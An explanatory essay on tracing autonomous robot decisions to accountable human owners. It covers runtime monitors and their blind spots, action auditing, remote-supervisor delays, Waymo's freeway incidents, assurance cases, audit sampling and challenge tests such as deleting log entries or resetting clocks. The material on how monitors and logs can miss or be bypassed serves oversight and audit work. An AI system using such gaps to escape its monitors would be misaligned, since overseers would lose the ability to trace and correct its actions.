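California has introduced a similar order for driverless cars. Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials can send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, which cars must leave and stay out of for the duration of the incident. Officials can direct a fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The order has an issuer and a scope, but a car cannot work out for itself when the incident has ended and the order has expired.

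A robot may also lose track of the issuer of an instruction. Claims Journal describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection and the officer was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo recalled its software and finished the update on 6 November 2026. A sensible rule for the hospital is that a permission lapses when the robot can no longer confirm it, but an order to stop remains in force until somebody lifts it.

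A delegation establishes whose authority the robot was using, but it does not prevent any action by itself. Another program has to compare the delegation with what the robot is about to do.

### Building a monitor from a rule

A runtime monitor can make that comparison. ROSMonitoring builds monitors for robots based on ROS, a widely used system through which a robot's programs exchange messages. Engineers specify which messages to watch and the rule they must obey. The tool places a monitor on the channels that carry those messages, and a separate program, the oracle, checks whether the messages so far obey the rule. The monitor can either report a violation or hold back the offending message.

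The rule from the decision graph will serve as an example:

`G (act → Y ((¬act ∧ ¬revoke) S auth))`

It requires an authorisation before each action that the robot has neither used nor lost. The monitor does not need to store the whole history to check this. It needs one yes-or-no value, `ok`, which starts as "no". For each message, it does two things in order:

```
if act and not ok: report a violation
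ok = auth or (ok and not act and not revoke)
```

Here is the run in which the robot returned to the physiotherapy corridor after closing time:

| Time | Message | `ok` before | Verdict | `ok` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:54 | `auth` | No | No violation | Yes |
| 1:55 | `act` | Yes | No violation | No |
| 2:00 | `revoke` | No | No violation | No |
| 2:05 | `act` | No | Violation | No |

If an authorisation and a withdrawal arrived in the same step, `ok` would become "yes", which is the less safe result. Engineers can avoid this by giving withdrawals priority. They also need a separate `ok` value for each door and corridor. Every relevant command has to be sent as a message, because a monitor on the message channels cannot detect a choice made inside a single program.

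Farrell and colleagues describe two uses of ROSMonitoring. For a robot arm that removes space debris, engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as choosing a good point to grasp and applying the right force, and the monitors detected faults they had inserted. In a simulated warehouse from a US robotics competition, a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker. Both cases show that monitors can catch violations of written rules, but they provide less evidence about faults that nobody expected.

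A monitor that holds back messages can enforce an envelope. One that only watches and then stops the robot is the weakest of these methods, because it acts after the violation has begun. At 2:05, such a monitor would stop the robot just inside the corridor, among the patients it was supposed to avoid.

### What a monitor cannot decide

A monitor sees only the part of a run that has already happened. Some rules need more than that, however long the monitor waits:

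| Rule | Can a finite run prove a violation? | Can it prove compliance for good? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters a ward without authorisation | Yes | No |
| The robot eventually delivers the medicines | No | Yes |
| Every call for help eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Every call for help gets an answer within 20 seconds | Yes | No |

No monitor can determine whether the third rule holds, because an unanswered call might still be answered later and a future call might go unanswered. Adding a deadline turns it into the fourth rule, which a monitor with its own clock can enforce. Without a clock, the monitor would never detect a missing answer, because no message would arrive to signal it. Many of the properties that engineers proved about the satellite team contain "eventually", so they too would need deadlines before a monitor could take over from the proofs when the software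 changes.

A single run also cannot establish that somebody could have prevented a harm. Counterfactual responsibility depends on the choices people could have made, so the hospital still needs a model of those choices. A single run is also not enough to check a rule that the robot must treat all patients alike, because that requires comparing at least two runs.

Like a proof about the decision agent, a monitor that reads only the detector's messages also inherits the detector's mistakes.

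### Checks on each action in a sterility test

*RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks a robot's actions as it tests medical products for contamination. The test involves filtering the products, using thin needles, flexible tubes and transparent containers that are hard for robots to see and grip. The system can check whether an action is feasible before the robot takes it and whether it succeeded afterwards. Each check returns a decision, a confidence, an explanation and, after a failure, a plan for recovery.

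A check combines the results of several specialised programs, called verifiers. One may read touch sensors in the gripper. Another may draw the scene as it should look after a successful action and compare the drawing with the camera image. The system can produce an audit trail of what the robot did, when, with which objects, and why each step succeeded or failed. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes a storage system that identifies such records by their hashes, so that any change is detectable.

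In the main demonstration, a robot had to insert a transparent canister into a tray, but somebody unexpectedly moved the canister and the grasp failed. RobAuditor recorded the failure and produced a recovery plan, and the robot then completed the insertion. Kenghagho and colleagues estimate that the robot's actions, including the checks, usually have a success probability above 0.90, but they had little data and had to assume a simple statistical model. They also state that their system does not perform formal verification.

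For a task with several steps, RobAuditor's published algorithm multiplies the steps' confidences and reports that the whole task failed if the product is below 0.5. If seven steps each pass with confidence 0.9, the product is 0.48, so the algorithm reports a failure even though every step passed. It collects explanations only from failed steps, so this verdict has no explanation. A technician would have a record that a sterility test failed, with no reason given.

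RobAuditor's recovery plans are also new plans made at runtime, so a hospital would have to check them against its authorisation rules. The verifiers also need owners. Kenghagho and colleagues point out that anyone can write a verifier, and want future work to regulate this. The robot may also postpone a check until the task is over, in which case the check provides evidence but cannot prevent anything.

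### When a supervisor's approval can affect the result

The most obvious way to handle an unplanned decision is to ask a person, but this gives her control only if her answer arrives in time. With a remote supervisor, the reaction time `t` in the stopping-distance formula, `d = v·t + v²/(2a)`, has four parts:

`t = picture delay + human reaction + order delay + robot's reaction`

Markey's office found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that disclosed them, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The table below is based on assumed values of 0.2 seconds for the delay each way, 0.2 seconds for the robot to react and 1 metre per second squared for braking. The assumed reaction time for a supervisor who is already watching is 1.5 seconds. If she is busy with another robot, it is the full 20 seconds that the register allows for answering an alert.

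| Who stops the robot | Total delay | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own safety controller | 0.2 s | 0.7 m | 0.11 m |
| A supervisor who is watching | 2.1 s | 2.6 m | 0.68 m |
| The same supervisor with delays of 0.5 s each way | 2.7 s | 3.2 m | 0.86 m |
| A supervisor who is busy | 20.6 s | 21.1 m | 6.2 m |

If a patient steps out of a doorway two metres ahead of a robot at full speed, only the safety controller can stop it in time. An attentive supervisor has a chance only if the robot is travelling at 0.8 metres per second or less. At full speed, doubling the normal network delay in both directions would add 40 centimetres to the stopping distance, while the robot would travel more than 18 metres further if she were looking at another robot. In a hospital, it therefore makes more sense to give her fewer robots to watch than to buy a faster network.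 For a car at 15 metres per second, the same extra delay would add 6 metres.

The decision graph should include the operator's stop button only where the robot is far enough from the hazard for the button to work. When the robot is closer than that, she could not have prevented the harm, so the record should not say that she allowed the robot's decision. Investigators can determine which case applied after an accident if the log contains the robot's speed and its distance from the patient when the picture reached the operator.

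If the robot stands still until the operator approves, her decision always determines whether it moves, but she may approve a situation that no longer exists. By the time her answer arrives, the picture she judged is 1.9 seconds old, and someone walking at 1.2 metres per second has moved more than two metres. The robot must check its path again before it moves.

A person who has to take over physically needs much longer. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer in Austin took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car, then nearly a minute, while in contact with the company, to disengage the driving system and move the car to a garage. This is fast enough to clear a road but too slow to prevent a collision.

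Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. This works because cars request help only occasionally, although all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to say how often. But helpers have no decision to make when a car does not detect that it needs help.

### Influence that leaves no message

Robots also affect one another without communicating. For example, robot 2 slows down at a junction, robot 5 detects it as an obstacle and takes a detour, and a patient falls. The log contains two unlinked decisions, each correct under its own rules. Audita, which traces harm through signed messages, would not connect them because it assumes that the record includes all influence between the parties.

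The hospital can record part of this influence. If the robots carry markers that their cameras recognise, robot 5 can log "robot 2, nearly stationary" instead of "obstacle" as the reason for its detour. An investigator can then rerun both robots in simulation with robot 2 moving at its normal speed and see whether robot 5 still takes the detour. She has to simulate both because replaying robot 5 alone would keep robot 2's movements fixed.

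Before deployment, engineers can include several robots in one decision graph and look for loops, such as two robots that each reverse to let the other pass. Someone has to own the rules for how the robots react to each other, since neither the owner of robot 2's speed nor the owner of robot 5's route controls the combination. If all the robots come from one manufacturer, its safety director is the natural choice. With robots from two manufacturers, the hospital would have to name someone.

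People can influence a robot's decisions by changing its surroundings. Porters may discover that a trolley left in the main corridor makes the robot take another route, and start leaving one there when they want it out of the way. No log entry would identify them, but a sudden rise in detours at certain hours would give the head of logistics a reason to ask why.

### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

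In November 2026, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were using their cars to hold back traffic while others cleared debris. A Waymo car edged towards a gap near the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line after officers closed the gap, Potter writes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

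*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the recall documents' totals of eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| May | Freeway rides stop after cars enter construction zones | Waymo |
| Later in the year | Freeway rides resume | Waymo |
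| 5 and 6 November | Cars enter a closure and try to pass a police roadblock | No named person |
| 11 November | Ban on driverless freeway operation in California | California's Department of Motor Vehicles |
| By 18 November | Freeway rides stop in the other states too | Waymo |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls with the federal regulator | Waymo |

The California order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, so the pause there was the company's own decision. A Department of Motor Vehicles spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed similar incidents on 18 May. Neither Potter nor Claims Journal names anyone at Waymo who approved the return to freeways or reports whether a remote helper advised any of the cars.

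Nobody could have listed each closure in advance, but by June Waymo had told the federal regulator about more than a dozen incursions into freeway work zones. Whoever approved the return therefore knew, or should have known, about this kind of failure and can reasonably be asked what evidence showed that it was fixed. The police roadblock is a harder case, because the officers gave their order by moving their cars, and the software had to recognise that movement as an order.

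Waymo had not finished its remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed the recall, so it stopped allowing its cars to drive on freeways. This narrower envelope works even though the underlying fault remains. The Department of Motor Vehicles will lift its restriction only after Waymo shows that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A hospital could do the same with the physiotherapy corridor. The head of logistics would close it to robots after the first unexplained incident and reopen it only with a dated decision that cites the evidence for the repair.

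## Judging whether the claim has been shown

The hospital and the manufacturer now have a decision register, a checked graph, proofs about the decision agent, a sealed log and a program that enforces the approved limits. An auditor or regulator has to decide whether together these show that every decision leads back to an accountable owner. The claim could be false even if each item is sound. For example, the proofs might cover version 4.2 of the decision agent while the robot runs version 4.3, or the register might omit a class of decision that appears in the graph.

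### The assurance case

An *assurance case* is a written argument that connects the evidence to the claim. If the claim is that a system is safe, engineers call the argument a *safety case*. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the structure of an assurance case. A top claim rests on sub-claims, which rest on further sub-claims, evidence or openly declared assumptions. Each step needs a written reason why the lower statements are enough to support the upper one. Many steps also need a *side-claim*. For example, "every row of the register has an owner" supports "every decision has an owner" only if the side-claim "the register lists every class of decision" is true.

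Hawkins writes that most safety arguments make their claims probable without proving them. Bloomfield and Rushby are stricter and want the supporting statements to entail the claim, because a step that only "strongly suggests" its conclusion may hide a flaw. The stricter standard is right for a claim about every decision, since one decision that can't be attributed makes the claim false. The evidence can still be uncertain, but whoever makes the argument must consider all credible doubts, list those that remain, and be confident that none would change the decision to accept the claim.

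The robot's case might look like this, if the hospital and the manufacturer have done all the work described so far:

| Sub-claim | Proved | Tested | Merely asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners: every class of decision has a suitable owner | Nothing | Owners can explain their decisions and stop them | The register lists every class |
| Graph: every action needs a valid authorisation, and someone could have prevented each harm | Both hold for every path in the graph | The supervisor can see and react as the graph assumes | The graph includes every real choice |
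| Software: the robot follows the graph | Version 4.2 of the agent obeys its rules, given its beliefs | Commands that bypass the agent do not move the robot | The operating system and processor run the code correctly |
| Record: every decision leaves an entry that nobody can alter unnoticed | Nothing | The checking program detects altered and missing entries | Nobody has stolen a signing key |
| Operation: the claim stays true as the robot and hospital change | The limit-enforcing program refuses commands outside its limits | The robot stays within them when a lift or the network fails | Nobody installs an update without approval |

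The auditor should spend most of her time on the last column. She can test some assertions. For instance, to check whether the register is complete, she can list every command that the motors and locks accept and look for the row that covers each one.

She should also ask what each piece of evidence shows. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For example, "the model checker found no violation" is something measured. The useful claim, "the robot never enters a ward without permission", also depends on the formula and the agent's beliefs being right.

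### What published guidance asks for

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed guidance for a robot like this. It has eight stages, from defining where the robot will operate to verifying that it meets its safety requirements. Each stage comes with a template for the matching part of the safety case.

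The stage on hazards is the most useful for attribution because it requires developers to analyse the robot's decision points. For example, an indoor robot with an object in its path can continue at the same speed, slow down, change its path or stop. The developers record the outcome of each option for every combination of whether the object is really there and whether the robot believes it is. Continuing at the same speed towards an undetected object leads to a collision, while stopping may create an obstruction. An auditor can compare this analysis with the register, and any decision point without a row disproves the side-claim that the register is complete.

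The SACE template's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, so attribution needs a separate argument. Hawkins and colleagues also leave out managing safety after deployment, teams of collaborating robots, and legal and ethical questions. The hospital therefore gets little help with the last row of its table or with tasks that pass between robots.

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends that developers trace each requirement through the design and into the deployed system. Chance and colleagues describe an IEEE standard that defines testable levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders. A hospital could write these levels into its purchase contract.

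*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, proposes audits modelled on those of company accounts. Independent auditors would check risk assessments made before deployment, an audit trail for analysing failures, and compliance with local rules. The result for each audit rule would be either compliant or non-compliant. This works for a requirement such as "every row names someone who currently holds the post", but less well for "the owner understands the detector's weaknesses", because the auditor has to use judgement.

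### Why sampling cannot establish "every"

The obvious check is to draw decisions from the log at random and trace each one to its owner. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 and all are attributable. If a fraction *p* of all decisions were unattributable, the probability of drawing *n* good ones in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

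Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains its use in drug safety, where it is a standard way to set an upper limit on how common a side effect could be if nobody in a trial had it. For 3,000 clean samples, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

That sounds low, but a robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift.

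| Clean samples | Upper bound on failures | Unattributed decisions per shift that the sample cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,880 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 288 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 29 |
| 864,000 | 0.00035% | 1 |

Showing that the robot makes fewer than one unattributable decision per shift would take more than 864,000 sampled decisions with no failures, which is as many as it makes in three shifts. At a minute each, a person would need more than seven years of full-time work to check them. A program could look up the owner of every entry much faster, and the hospital should run one. But even a complete check of three past shifts only puts an upper bound on how often unattributable decisions may occur in later shifts, and only if nothing important changes.

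The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad entry. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%. She can measure the share she catches by having a colleague plant false entries among the samples. Each kind of decision also needs its own bound. If only 30 of the 3,000 samples concern drawer locks, up to about 10% of drawer decisions could be unattributable. She should therefore draw a separate sample for each row of the register.

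Worst of all, a decision that the robot never logged cannot appear in any sample from the log.

Aviation has the same problem with rare failures. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support the failure rate required of airliners, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Regulators can certify aircraft because they already have good reason to think the design has few or no critical faults. Without that prior confidence, *n* hours of testing without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* failure-free hours. If the assessors start out 95% confident that there are no critical faults, the same test makes another 10*n* failure-free hours likely.

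### Blocking what nobody can attribute

The hospital can get this prior confidence from a mechanism that blocks unattributed actions. The program that enforces the robot's limits already sits between the decision software and the motors and locks. It can also refuse any command that lacks a register row, a current owner or a valid authorisation, and write the log entry for each permitted command before releasing it. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* recommends a similar "governor" between hard-to-analyse components and the rest of the system.

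The claim that every decision is attributable then follows from a proof about one small program and the assumption that no command can reach the motors or locks without passing through it. The auditor can check that assumption by sampling, and should start from physical events instead of log entries. If a counter inside a drawer shows 412 openings and the log shows 411, something opened the drawer without going through the program, and the claim is false.

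Braking must never wait for this check, so it needs a standing authorisation with its own owner. The robot's fallback for when the program rejects a command also needs a standing authorisation with its own owner.

The program cannot check whether the named owner understands what she signed, so the auditor has to find that out herself.

### Five challenge tests

The auditor can also try to break the chain from decision to owner. She should choose for herself when to test and which decisions to test, run the tests in an empty corridor, and delete entries only from a copy of the log.

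| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the detour's owner from the register, then block the main corridor | The robot takes no detour, logs the refusal and alerts the chief operating officer | It takes the detour under the old name, or stops in a fire doorway |
| Let a delegation expire while the robot is offline | The robot does not enter the corridor | It enters because no withdrawal has reached it |
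| Delete log entries | The checking program identifies the gap and who had custody of the entries | It reports a complete log |
| Replay a past decision | The software makes the same choice, and a different one when the auditor makes the logged reason false | Nobody can find the right version, or the choice doesn't depend on the logged reason |
| Ask a named owner to explain a decision | She explains the rule, why she approved it and what would make her withdraw it | She reads out the log or refers the auditor to the manufacturer |

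Some of these tests have easy and hard versions. The auditor should delete unsealed log entries as well as sealed ones, and report how many minutes of decisions the hospital could lose this way. For the delegation test, she should also set the robot's clock back an hour, because the robot may then treat an expired permission as valid.

The interview is the hardest test to fake if the auditor picks an awkward decision and gives no notice. The auditor might ask the head of logistics why the robot passed the physiotherapy rooms at 13:42 last Tuesday. Answering "The main corridor was blocked" only repeats the log. A good answer would also explain why the route past those rooms was on the map at that hour and what the head of logistics knew about how the detector handles people on crutches. She doesn't need to know how the neural network works.

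A failed test disproves the claim even if the others pass, so the hospital has to repair the fault or narrow the claim. Passing all five tests rules out only the faults the auditor thought of. She should repeat the tests after each major update.

### Warning signs

Some patterns suggest that the names in the register mean little:

- One person owns thousands of classes of decision. Reviewing 3,000 rows every quarter at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, nearly all her working time. Owning one procedure that covers thousands of detours is normal.
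- People approve documents faster than anyone can read them. A 12,000-word procedure takes about 50 minutes to read, so a signature 90 seconds after it arrived needs explaining. The approver may have read a draft, in which case she should be able to discuss it.
- The program that blocks unattributed actions never refuses anything. In a hospital where corridors close and permissions expire, a year without a refusal suggests that someone has switched it off or set its limits too wide.
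- The register's last row, for decisions that no other row covers, appears in the log more often each month.
- Nearly all the documents in the assurance case date from the weeks before the audit.

The last sign suggests that the case was written to justify a finished robot, one of the main criticisms of assurance cases.

### The criticism that such cases invite confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have prevented the loss.

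Hawkins names Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, as probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She objects to confirmation bias, to cases written after the design is complete and to cases that are only paperwork. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she also wrote that some industries that use such approaches, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The higher accident rates are weak evidence against safety cases, since drilling for oil at sea is dangerous anyway.

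Supporters accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the risk of confirmation bias credible and the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, though they add that few safety methods have better evidence. They list better allocation of responsibility, which the hospital wants from its case, among the benefits that have been claimed but not properly tested. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

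Hawkins's remedy is to have the authors challenge their own argument at every level before independent reviewers do. A challenge may contradict a claim directly or dispute the link between the claim and its support. In his simplified example of an insulin pump, the authors notice that their list of hazards omits allergic reactions, which earlier pumps caused, so they add the hazard and a new claim about it. They also record the challenges that fail, so that readers can see what was considered. Hawkins has so far illustrated the method only with this example.

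In the robot's case, somebody might challenge the claim that the head of logistics can close a corridor by pointing out that she was on leave for two weeks in August and nobody else had access. The hospital could respond by naming a deputy who has passed the same tests. An auditor who finds no such challenges in the record should assume that nobody looked for them. The auditor can also ask a separate team to argue the opposite of the top claim, that at least one decision has no accountable owner, and judge how strong its argument is.

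Language models can help with this search, but their instructions can introduce the same bias. A review prompt in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) instructs a model to identify issues first and then defeaters, which are reasons an argument may fail. If the model finds no issues, the prompt lets it skip the search for defeaters and explain why the case is perfect. The auditor should require a search for defeaters even when the model finds no issues.

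She also shouldn't accept a single confidence score for the whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed way of calculating one gives trustworthy results in practice. A score of 97% also wouldn't show which sub-claim was weak. It is more useful for her to list the remaining doubts, with the name of the person who accepted each one and the restrictions that apply until someone resolves it. For example, if nobody has shown that the register covers decisions made during a lift failure, the robot can stay on one floor until someone does.
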